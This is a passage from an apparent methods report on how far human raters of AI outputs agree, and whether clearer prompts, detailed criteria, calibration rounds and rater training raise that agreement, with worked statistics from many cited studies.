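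The same raters can rate some of the contested items again a few weeks later, mixed with easy ones. Raters who change their answers on both kinds were probably not paying attention. Those who change only their answers on the contested items may have no firm opinion or may be switching between two interpretations. If raters give the same answers again, differing interpretations, taste, strictness and expertise remain possible causes of the disagreement.

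Besides "yes" and "no," the form could let raters answer "both are reasonable" or "the instruction is unclear." If many choose one of these, the original form gave them no way to report their doubts. If they still split between "yes" and "no," each may see only one meaning in the instruction, or they may understand it the same way and disagree about the summary.

**5. The strongest test is to change only the prompt's wording and rate the same output again.** The earlier steps only show which explanations fit. The summary has to stay the same, since a new one written from the clearer prompt might raise agreement just by being better.

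Suppose the summary lists the antibiotic tablets that a patient took home but not the drip given in the hospital. A researcher could randomly assign new raters to three groups. One group sees the original instruction, another sees "list drugs given only during the hospital stay," and the third sees "list drugs to take for a limited time after discharge." The researcher would also have to change any rating question that repeats the instruction.

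| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The original wording divides raters, the hospital group says "no" and the discharge group says "yes" | The original wording caused most of the split |
| All three groups are divided in about the same proportion | The cause is something else, such as taste or expertise |
| Only one of the new wordings produces agreement | The other wording is still unclear, or raters disagree about how to apply it |
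| Agreement also rises on items whose wording did not change | The groups differ in some other way, such as how carefully they worked |

Fairly small groups could show a large effect. If 69% of clinicians would normally say "yes," a group of 15 would all say it by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Detecting a smaller improvement would require more raters. The researcher should also repeat the test with several summaries, in case one is unusual.

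## Does a clearer prompt raise agreement?

Clearer prompts probably help raters agree, but the measured gains are small. There seems to be no experiment in which people rated the same output before and after someone reworded an ambiguous instruction.

Rewriting the prompt and running the model again is a poor test of whether a clearer prompt raises agreement, because the new output may itself be easier to agree on. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how experts judge long answers from AI systems, found substantially higher agreement for three systems of clearly different quality than for all six, some of which were about equally good.

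A fair test keeps the output fixed and changes only what the raters know about the task.

### When the output changes too

In *Anesthesiologists' Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to measure the quality of the answers, but their design also lets us compare agreement with and without a clearer prompt. In spring 2024, they gave GPT-4 ten questions that patients often ask, such as whether epidurals are dangerous. They submitted each question once on its own and once with an added prompt explaining that the user was a patient about to have an operation. Twenty-six anesthesiologists then rated all 20 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the panel's ICCs with 95% confidence intervals.

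| Criterion | Without the added prompt | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.65 (0.24 to 0.90) | 0.63 (0.20 to 0.89) |
| Completeness | 0.65 (0.24 to 0.90) | 0.64 (0.21 to 0.89) |
| Coherence | 0.41 (−0.28 to 0.83) | 0.69 (0.33 to 0.91) |

Agreement on correctness and completeness was about the same with and without the added prompt. Agreement on coherence looks better with it, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be chance. These figures describe the mean of 26 raters. For a single anesthesiologist, the Spearman–Brown formula gives only 0.06 to 0.07 for correctness and completeness. These values are probably low partly because the answers differed little in quality, since the median rating for nearly every one was 3, 3.5 or 4.

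This is weak evidence against clearer prompts. Each ICC is based on only ten answers, and the added prompt did not resolve any ambiguity, because someone who asks "Will the epidural affect my baby?" is fairly obviously a patient. The outputs had probably changed as well, since Werry and colleagues found in an earlier step that GPT-4's answers to the same question varied across five prompts and repeated attempts.

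### A test with fixed outputs

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, came closer to a fair test. They took 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to compare LLMs and had GPT-4o sort them into types, which could overlap, by how much they left open.

| Type | Example | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.2% |
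| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.5% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 1.9% |

Few of the prompts had two distinct meanings. Far more allowed many good answers or left out something about the user. The experiment is therefore mainly about missing information, and only slightly about ambiguity like that in "temporary medication."

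Three LLMs agreed that 1,881 of the prompts needed more context. For each prompt, one of these models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each question. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up question might be whether the user has hypertension, and the picked answer might be "yes." Prompts had about nine questions each on average. People checked the questions for 154 of the prompts and considered about 76% of those questions important.

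Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters received the context. In the second, only the raters received it, so the responses were the same as in the first. In the third, both received it, and the models generated new responses.

Raters compared two responses to the same prompt and chose one or called a tie. The study used three pairs of models, with 100 examples for each pair. Three people judged each example in each setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The researchers randomly assigned each rater to a setting, so differences between the settings are evidence of a causal effect. The table shows the agreement among human raters, with the gain over the first setting in brackets.

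| Models compared | No context | Only raters see it | Models and raters see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% (+4.3) | 76.0% (+5.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% (+5.3) | 74.7% (+8.7) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% (+2.7) | 74.3% (+3.0) |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons, but none of the gains with the outputs held fixed was statistically significant. The only significant gain, 8.7 points, came from a comparison in which the outputs had also changed.

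A hundred examples are too few to detect such small gains reliably. By a rough calculation, a gain had to be about six points to reach significance. Across the three pairs of models combined, agreement with fixed outputs rose from 69.3% to 73.4%. If context had no effect, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time, assuming that the 300 examples are independent. They may not be, because the same prompts could appear with several pairs of models, but the gain is probably still real.

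LLM judges gained 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all six gains were significant. A gain of 2.7 points was significant for LLM judges but not for people, partly because of sample size, since the LLM judges seem to have rated responses to all 1,881 prompts.

### How far above chance?

The agreement measure used by Malaviya and colleagues makes high values, such as 75%, easy to reach. For each example, they calculated the share of raters who gave the most common answer. This is 100% if all three raters agree, 67% if two do, and 33% if each gives a different answer.

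With only two possible answers, at least two of three raters always match, so agreement could never fall below 67%. Random votes would produce 75%. Ties lower this figure because they make three different answers possible. Suppose raters vote at random, a tenth of their votes are ties and the rest are split evenly between the two models. All three then agree 18.3% of the time, two agree 69.5% of the time, and all three differ 12.2% of the time. The expected agreement is:

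0.183 × 100% + 0.695 × 67% + 0.122 × 33% = 69%

If a fifth of the votes are ties, it falls to 65%.

This calculation depends on whether the published figures count a tie as a third answer. The paper gives two versions of each figure and describes the main one, used in the table above, as excluding ties. The labels seem to be swapped, because one of the main figures is 66.0%, which would be impossible with only two answers. All nine main figures also fit 100 examples with three votes each, so the researchers cannot have dropped any examples.

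Chance agreement was therefore probably between 65% and 69%. If chance agreement was 69%, the observed rates of 66% to 76% ranged from three points below chance to seven points above it. Perfect agreement would have been 31 points above chance.

The paper also reports how often each model won by majority vote, excluding examples without a majority. These win rates and the agreement rates are enough to reconstruct how the raters' votes matched in the 300 examples for each setting.

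| | No context | Only raters see it | Models and raters see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two agree | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All three differ | 53 | 32 | 32 |
| Pairs of raters that match | 44.6% | 50.4% | 53.6% |

When the outputs stayed the same, giving raters the context raised kappa from about 0.05 to 0.15 if a tenth of the votes were ties, or from about 0.13 to 0.23 if a fifth were. These estimates assume that neither model was more popular overall. In both cases, raters who knew much more about the user still agreed only a little more often than they would by chance.

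More than half of the gain with fixed outputs came from the drop in three-way splits, from 53 to 32. In a three-way split, one rater calls a tie and the other two choose opposite winners, so context may have helped partly by giving undecided raters a reason to choose.

### Context or checklist?

Even the second setting changed the raters' task as well as their information. Raters who saw the context had to mark whether each response met each requirement in it before choosing the better response, while raters without context only chose. The checklist alone could have raised agreement. In a small experiment in *LMUnit* (2024), Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 when people compared responses freely and 0.52 when they answered specific test questions about them.

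The LLM judges' instructions differed in a similar way. They were told to decide which response was better when they had no context, but to check each requirement and prefer the response that met more when they did. A fourth group of raters, given a checklist based only on the original prompt, would have helped separate the effect of the context from that of the checklist.

Malaviya and colleagues also looked at only the examples in which one response met more requirements than the other. Human agreement on these was 77% to 83%. The paper reports this as a gain of 8.8 to 15.4 points, but it uses the baseline for LLM judges. Against the human baseline, the gain is 10.7 to 13.4 points. This gain can't be attributed to context alone, because it compares a selection of easier examples with all examples. The result does suggest that people can apply explicit requirements fairly consistently when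 the responses differ on them.

Context affected the raters' verdicts as well as their agreement. The table shows the percentage of majority votes each model won, in the order the models are named. The remaining votes were ties.

| Models | Raters | No context | Only raters see it | Models and raters see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
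| Claude, Llama | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma, Jamba | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When the responses stayed the same, adding context reversed the LLM judges' ranking of two model pairs and turned a near tie into a lead for Llama, but it reversed none of the human rankings. The human rankings of two pairs reversed only when the models wrote new responses, so those reversals could be due to how well each model used the context.

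When people and LLM judges saw the context, the share of their explanations that focused on surface features such as style, tone and length also fell by 5 to 7 points, according to a classification by GPT-4o. This suggests that the context changed the standard they applied.

### Giving raters the user's request

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, ran a smaller test in which raters did not have to fill in a checklist of requirements. Crowdworkers rated the same replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, but with different amounts of background. People, not an LLM, had written the replies. In each condition, three workers rated each reply's relevance and three rated its usefulness. The table shows the kappas.

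| Background shown to raters | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The whole earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's own request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's request as stated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Agreement was highest when raters saw a single message in which the user said what kind of film they wanted. That message is the closest equivalent here to a prompt.

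More background did not always help. Raters of usefulness also saw the user's response to the recommendation, which could conflict with the earlier conversation. For example, a user might say they had already seen a film, then say they would watch it when it was recommended again. Raters who saw only part of the conversation could miss the contradiction, while those who saw all of it had to decide which message to rely on.

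Raters who saw GPT-4's statement of the user's request agreed no more than raters who saw no background. Some raters found that the GPT-4 summaries did not convey the user's emotions, and Siro and colleagues suspect that inaccuracies in the generated text also lowered agreement. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a clarification written by someone other than the user can still be wrong, including the invented context in *Contextualized Evaluations*.

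With 40 conversations and three raters each, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between these kappas could be due to chance. The researchers tested whether each kappa differed from zero, but not whether the kappas differed from each other. The raters without background often could not tell what the user had asked for, so the study is better evidence about the effect of hiding a request from raters than about the effect of rewording an unclear one.

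Context can probably make a much larger difference when the right answer depends entirely on it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses where which one is better changes with the user's situation. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the response about vitamins and history, while a student in a business competition should prefer the one about sales.

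When people saw the context, they made the intended choice in 95% to 97% of 100 samples. At that rate, two raters would agree at least 90% of the time. But the researchers designed the examples to be easy to judge with the context, and did not ask people to judge them without it. The result is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what a clearer prompt would normally achieve.

### Raters can be surer without agreeing more

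A clearer task could reduce each rater's own doubts without bringing different raters closer together. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured the two effects separately. Crowdworkers rated the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 online comments. For each item, they marked the range of scores they would accept, rather than a single score. A wide range meant a rater was unsure, and ranges with little overlap meant raters disagreed.

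New groups then rated the same items with added context. Word pairs came with a sentence using each word, and comments came with the earlier comment they replied to. Across all 50 items, context made raters significantly surer of their answers in both tasks. But disagreement also rose, by 2.1% for the words and 3.5% for the comments, though neither increase was significant by the researchers' threshold.

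Other groups received new guidelines instead of context. Separate workers had produced these by discussing their disagreements and agreeing on rules, for instance that antonyms count as similar. Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect on either measure.

Both changes worked better on the items that seemed to need them:

- On the five items in each task about which raters had been least sure, context reduced uncertainty by 21% for words and 26% for comments.
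- On the five items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced it by 22% for words and 11% for comments.

Part of these reductions may be an artifact, because items selected for extreme results tend to have less extreme ones the next time, even if nothing has changed. But the same items showed no significant improvement when raters received the other kind of help, so the artifact probably does not explain the full reductions.

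Neither task involved LLM outputs, and five items are very few, but the distinction still matters for prompts. More detail about a patient might make each clinician surer of what a discharge summary should contain, yet leave them divided over whether "temporary" refers to the hospital stay or the time afterwards. An instruction that specifies which period is meant would be more useful than a longer one that doesn't.

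The guidelines also had gaps. Under one, words counted as more similar if they were cause and effect, but raters could still disagree about whether a pair fit that description. On the word pairs with the most disagreement, the guidelines made raters less sure of their answers, perhaps by drawing attention to meanings they had not considered.

### The evidence behind the Ghent recommendation

Deschepper and colleagues support their call for clearer prompts by citing *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025), but that paper does not test whether clearer prompts help people agree.

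Borse and colleagues studied LLMs as raters. Two people classified passages from the discussions of 14 groups of physics students, for instance by whether a passage mentioned a physics concept. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 then classified 204 of these passages. The prompt in this study was the instruction to the LLM judge, including what this report calls the rating criteria. The researchers added examples to the prompt and had GPT-4o simplify its wording.

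Kappa between the LLM and the human classification rose by an average of 0.14 across four themes. This gain came from the combination of new wording, the choice of model and changes to settings such as temperature. The researchers report that the simplified prompt helped for every theme. However, they chose the best settings on the same data they used to report the results, which they acknowledge may have inflated the gains.

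The two people settled their classifications by discussion and counted as one rater in the analysis. Borse and colleagues do not report how often the pair agreed before discussion, and did not have them repeat the work with a clearer instruction. At most, the paper supports the narrower claim that clearer instructions can bring an LLM judge closer to a human consensus.

For human raters, the Ghent recommendation is sensible but untested. It is based on an observation made after the ratings, and the follow-up workshops on the prompt produced no published agreement figures. In Borgohain and Mariathas's HealthBench analysis, physicians disagreed more often about answers to unclear messages. That finding is correlational, and unclear messages may also lead to answers that are harder to judge.

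The causal evidence comes from the experiments that changed what raters knew about the same items, mostly by supplying missing information. This raised agreement modestly at most, and sometimes not at all. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement among three people rose more, from about 0.27 to 0.64, after the researchers clarified the codebook, which is a set of rating criteria and not a prompt.

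## Do clearer criteria and rater training raise agreement?

Clearer criteria can raise agreement greatly if they tell raters how to decide doubtful cases. In one randomized experiment, kappa was 0.15 with a short definition and 0.78 with detailed guidelines. Rater training probably helps too, but the evidence from evaluations of model output is weak because several of them remeasured agreement on items the raters had already scored or discussed.

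### From one broad judgment to several narrow ones

A rubric is a written set of criteria for what an output needs to earn each score. A checklist is a simple rubric made of yes-or-no questions. Both replace one broad judgment with several narrow ones. With a checklist, Anna and Ben might check whether a council summary lists every motion that passed and has fewer than 150 words, instead of judging whether it is good.

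With a checklist, Anna and Ben no longer have to decide for themselves which qualities matter. If a fixed rule turns their answers into a score, they can't weigh those qualities differently either. But the checklist's own questions can still be unclear. For example, "Does it list the decisions?" is as ambiguous on a checklist as in a prompt.

*WEBDEVJUDGE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experts agreed when comparing websites with and without a rubric. Two LLMs each built a site from the same request, such as "build a book review page," and the experts chose the better one or called a tie. Without a rubric, two experts gave the same answer for 65% of 100 pairs. The researchers then wrote a rubric for each of 50 requests, a tree of yes-or-no tests about the site's purpose, appearance and behavior in use. With these rubrics, two experts agreed on 92% of pairs. A third person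 used rubrics written by an LLM and agreed with the others about as often (90%).

The samples differed, but a gap of 27 points is too large to be due to chance alone. Most of the gap came from ties. When the researchers left ties out, agreement was already 91.3% without a rubric and rose only to 95.5% with one. Without the rubric, the experts had mostly disagreed about whether either site was better, and had rarely picked opposite winners. The rubric's list of tests gave them a common way to decide whether one site was better.

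But raters can disagree even on narrow questions. The HealthBench physicians judged one stated criterion at a time and still disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of their judgments were "met," chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is just under 0.4, close to the median of 0.36 for pairs of clinicians in the Ghent study. HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, lower than the 77.5% implied here, probably because it used a different measure.

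Rewriting HealthBench's worst criteria would probably not raise agreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explain only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about asking the user for missing context. Criteria that called for a value judgment divided physicians more than factual ones did, but the wording and length of the texts together explained only about 1% of the variance. The analysis compares finished criteria with each other, so it does not measure how much physicians would disagree without criteria.

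### Experiments that change only the instructions

The best evidence on criteria comes from an experiment on hate speech, not model output. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which raters give their own opinion, from prescriptive instructions, under which they apply one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

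The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
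| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Since the posts were the same and the groups were random, the difference between the last two rows must come almost entirely from the guidelines. Prevalence cannot explain it. Judging from the figures, the less common answer made up about a fifth of the answers in each group, so chance agreement was similar (67% to 71%).

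Raters who received the short definition agreed no more than those who gave a personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. This suggests that a one-line definition of "complete" in a prompt or rating form may help very little unless it also covers how to treat cases such as a postponed vote.

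The experiment measured agreement, but not whether raters applied the guidelines as the guideline writers intended. People also disagree about hate speech for moral reasons, so the effect may differ in size when raters judge a medication list.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested smaller changes by varying the wording of the instructions. They asked people to rate how offensive online comments were or to name the emotion in a text. Ten people responded to each combination of text and wording, and nobody saw more than one wording of the same task.

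Changes to the answer options had the clearest effects. For offensiveness, answers shifted significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the labels, changed their number or strength, or asked raters to state their confidence. For emotions, answers shifted when the researchers put typos in the labels, replaced the labels with synonyms, or added a request to be careful to the instruction. Defining the emotion task made no significant difference, which fits the result for the short definition of hate speech. Some participants may have stopped reading the instruction after the first few texts.

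A new wording can change people's answers without changing how often they agree. If it turns a split of 70% "yes" and 30% "no" into 30% "yes" and 70% "no", 58% of pairs agree under both wordings. The experiment therefore shows that wording affects what people answer, but not which wording produces more agreement.

Criteria can also be too detailed. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how a research team sorted television programs by level of violence. The team focused on getting raters to agree, and its definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed very well, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

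### Two answers or five?

A scale with more steps gives raters more ways to disagree. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted a model's answers into five levels, which separated, for example, a partial correction from an unchanged answer. Kappa was 0.68 when the researchers merged the five levels into two, but lower on the full scale, for which the paper gives two values, 0.45 and 0.54. The paper attributes the lower agreement to the rubric, because both people had followed the same written rules and still drew the boundaries differently.

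Merging levels can never lower percent agreement, since two raters who matched on five levels still match on two. Kappa can rise or fall because the agreement expected by chance also rises. The researchers merged the levels after collecting the answers, so no rater used a two-level form. On such a form, a rater who would have chosen a middle level has to choose one of the two options.

Some disagreement on long scales comes only from how people use them. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026) had two radiology fellows rate 500 summaries written for patients. For each summary, the fellows rated five statements, such as that it contained nothing inaccurate, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." One fellow chose the neutral midpoint more often. For one model's summaries, the two fellows' median accuracy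 scores were 5 and 4.

One rater agreed and the other disagreed in only 213 of 2,500 cases (8.5%). Yet Tasneem and colleagues describe agreement as mostly fair, with every coefficient below 0.529. A form with only two answers would have hidden the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree," but it would also have forced the rater who often chose the midpoint to pick a side, which might have created new disagreements.

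It is unclear whether yes-or-no questions are more reliable overall. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of 0.43 for clinicians who used graded scales in another medical benchmark, MedHELM. They compare it with the 2.4% of variance in HealthBench that they found was due to some physicians being stricter than others, but that percentage does not measure reliability. The comparable HealthBench value is the one just under 0.4. If the 0.43 is the reliability of a single clinician's ratings, the two formats were about equally reliable, although the questions and outputs differed.

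### What happens in a calibration round

Calibration takes place before the main rating begins. A full round has five steps:

1. The raters score the same few outputs alone.
2. They compare their scores.
3. They discuss each large difference until they know whether someone overlooked something or they understood the criterion differently.
4. Someone writes the outcome into the guideline.
5. The raters score new outputs alone, and the researchers measure agreement on those.

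Suppose Anna and Ben score ten summaries of council meetings and differ on three. They find that Ben missed a line in one summary and that the other two left out a postponed vote. Ben can correct his score for the one he misread, but the other two require a rule, such as "count a vote to postpone as a decision." If they then agree on ten summaries of other meetings, including some with postponed votes, the rule has probably worked. Agreement on the same ten would be weaker evidence, because they may just remember what they settled.

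The two raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of LLM advice, closely followed the early steps of rater training. They scored the same 10 responses on scales from 0 to 3, discussed differences of at least two points and agreed on how to handle recurring ambiguities. They also checked for consistent bias, such as one rater always scoring a quality too low. A two-point threshold saves time, but on a four-point scale it leaves many differences undiscussed.

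In *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of reflective writing by medical students, five teachers trained by scoring and discussing two essays, then two new sets of ten. After each set of ten, they revised a shared scoring guide. Training ended when the ICC for the total score reached 0.80. Using new essays each time was a good choice, but the stopping rule makes the final ICC look somewhat too high. An ICC from ten essays varies a lot by chance, so a team that continues until it reaches 0.80 will sometimes stop after a lucky set.

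A team can respond to disagreement by retraining the raters or refining the guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes both. In a pilot phase, several people label the same documents, and the team refines the guidelines where they disagree. People who join later label documents that already have reference answers. If they do poorly, the paper describes refining the guidelines again as preferable to retraining them.

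*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well LLMs clarify scientific tasks, used five practice cases to refine its scoring rubric. Where the annotator's scores differed from the ones expected, the team tightened the rubric's wording and kept the expected scores. Because the study had only one annotator, it shows how to find a vague criterion but not whether fixing it makes people agree.

### Agreement before and after a second round

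*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known rise in agreement between two rounds of rating. Three experts scored 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 after the first round to 0.71 after the second.

In the second round, the three experts reviewed scores for the same summaries wherever two of them differed by more than two points. If one expert's score stood apart and the other two were within a point of each other, only that expert had to check it again. Otherwise, all three did. They could see each other's first-round scores and discussed contested cases. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores toward the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

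Changing a few scores can produce a rise of this size, because alpha for numerical scores is based on squared differences:

alpha = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

In an invented example, 10% of score pairs differ by three points, 40% differ by one point and the rest match. The mean squared difference is 0.1 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3. If the value expected by chance is 2.2, alpha is 0.41. The raters then revisit only the three-point gaps and narrow each to one point. The mean squared difference falls to 0.5, and alpha rises to 0.77 if the chance value stays the same, although half of the pairs still differ.

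The SummEval figures therefore show that the experts resolved their largest differences, partly by correcting obvious mistakes, but not that they would have agreed better on another 1,600 summaries. After the second round, they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reanalyzes the scores by comparing each expert with the median of the other two. The average alpha was 0.75 for consistency but only 0.42 for relevance, which depends on what a rater considers important in an article.

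Some procedures require raters to agree. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three students scored summaries of product reviews from 1 to 5. If any two scores were at least two points apart, the students discussed them until all three were within one point. The largest disagreement this rule allows is for one student to differ from the other two by one point on every summary, which gives a mean squared difference of 2/3. If the scores have a variance of 1, the difference expected by chance is 2, so the rule alone would guarantee an alpha of at least 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff suggested for drawing conclusions.

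*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports two rounds of summary ratings, with an alpha of 0.70 in the first and 0.86 in the second. The paper attributes the better agreement on relevance to comprehensive guidelines. That is plausible, but the rise is evidence for this explanation only if the raters applied the guidelines independently.

Raters can agree more after revising answers, even without training. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people answered questions and then revised their own answers and those of others. Alpha rose from 0.82 to 0.89 for guessing the rating in a film review and from 0.69 to 0.73 for a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy also rose, so conformity alone doesn't explain the higher agreement. But people who revised someone else's answer were not working independently, and in a before-and-after study of training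 without a control group, gains like these would look like an effect of the training.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two raters, one of them the author, independently judged 120 conversations in which an AI agent handled a customer's request, such as cancelling a flight. Agreement was low on whether the agent had followed company policy. The raters then met once and added a rule that only the state at the end of the conversation counts, so an agent that corrects its own mistake has complied. They judged the same 120 conversations again, still independently.

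| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Expected by chance (calculated from kappa) | 49% | 63% |
| Kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |

The two raters agreed on 11 more conversations than before, but kappa did not improve. After the meeting, each answered "yes" at least 69% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance rose even more than the actual agreement. The rule seems to have made both raters more lenient without helping them pick out the same violations. Im had planned in advance to report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to lopsided answers, and it rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Which coefficient to rely on depends on what the ratings are for. If they are meant to identify agents that broke the rules, the unchanged kappa is a reason for caution.

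These agreement figures don't measure whether raters became more accurate. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) comes closer, because it compares seven reviewers with a set of reference scores in two rounds of about 400 ratings each. After the first round, six reviewers improved by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, and the seventh got slightly worse.

The researchers removed the seventh reviewer from the final panel. The remaining six gained an average of 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 points when all seven are included. Among the six, the two with the lowest first-round scores gained the most, which could partly be chance, since unusually low scores tend to rise the next time. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference scores, so its validity depends on the interpretation used to set those scores.

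### Training for clinical summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford et al., 2025) describes PDSQI-9, a nine-part instrument for rating LLM summaries of patient records. Croxford and colleagues developed it with a panel of nine specialists, who revised the definitions over three rounds. Three senior physicians tested it until they agreed on the wording and the scoring instructions.

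The seven physician raters were trained more thoroughly than raters in many evaluations. The senior physicians scored three example cases and used them in a live session. The raters then had practice days to ask questions and point out disagreements, after which they scored three new cases independently. They started the main task only after reaching agreement on these cases. The Ghent clinicians apparently had no such practice round.

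Croxford and colleagues report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867 and an alpha of 0.575. The ICC describes the reliability of a panel's mean rating. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.57 for a single rater from a panel of five, almost the same as the alpha. The table shows the same conversion for six of the attributes.

| Attribute | ICC, five raters | ICC, one rater (calculated) | Alpha |
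|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

Agreement was highest on whether the summary cited its sources properly, which a rater can look up. The low value for "comprehensible" probably reflects how little the scores varied, since most summaries scored 4 or 5. For "synthesized," raters first had to decide whether the notes offered an opportunity to combine information. They were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries, close to the 6% expected if five people each tossed a coin. Training had evidently not given them a shared understanding of what counted as an opportunity.

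The study has no agreement figures from before the training, so we can't tell how much the training helped. The researchers also instructed the models to make mistakes in some summaries to get a wide range of quality. A wide range makes sense for testing an instrument, but it raises the ICC, and the same raters might agree less about summaries from one good model.

### Frame-of-reference training

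Research on rater training is older and more extensive in personnel psychology, where people rate employees' performance. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what each dimension covers and what good or poor performance on it looks like. Raters practice on examples and compare their scores with experts' scores. The training resembles calibration, except that experts set the standard beforehand and raters do not negotiate it.

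The meta-analysis *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which covered more than four times as many studies as one from 1994, found that this training improves accuracy. In *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016), which tested people right after training and again two weeks later, trained raters gave scores closer to experts' scores than untrained raters did. Other kinds of training may also work. According to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, the 1994 meta-analysis found that teaching people to observe behavior carefully raised the accuracy of their ratings by 0.77 standard deviations, though few studies had examined this method.

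Comparing trained raters with untrained ones is more convincing than comparing two rounds of ratings by the same people, but a weak control group can make any training look good. *Rater training*, which tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, criticizes earlier research for this flaw. Using a stricter control group, it found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

These studies mostly measure accuracy, but *Grant Peer Review* also reports agreement. Reviewers who completed a brief training program before scoring research proposals had higher interrater reliability than those who did not, and they understood the rating scale better. They also spent more time reading the criteria, which may explain part of the effect. Experienced reviewers benefited too, and the researchers suspect that these reviewers overestimate how well they know the scale.

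Trials with surgeons have been less encouraging. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they judged how trainees sutured and tied knots. Training had no significant effect on reliability, although the results tended to favor it. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review, describes a study in which eight surgeons rated a video of a knot. Reliability was 0.71 with a training video and 0.80 without one. However, the training video only warned of common rating errors, and 0.80 leaves little room for improvement. Both trials had so few raters that they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

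For LLM outputs, rater training is most likely to help when a criterion is vague and experts can show with examples what does and doesn't meet it. Training will probably help less with a checklist of plain facts, since people already agree on those.

### Adjudication settles a label, not the disagreement

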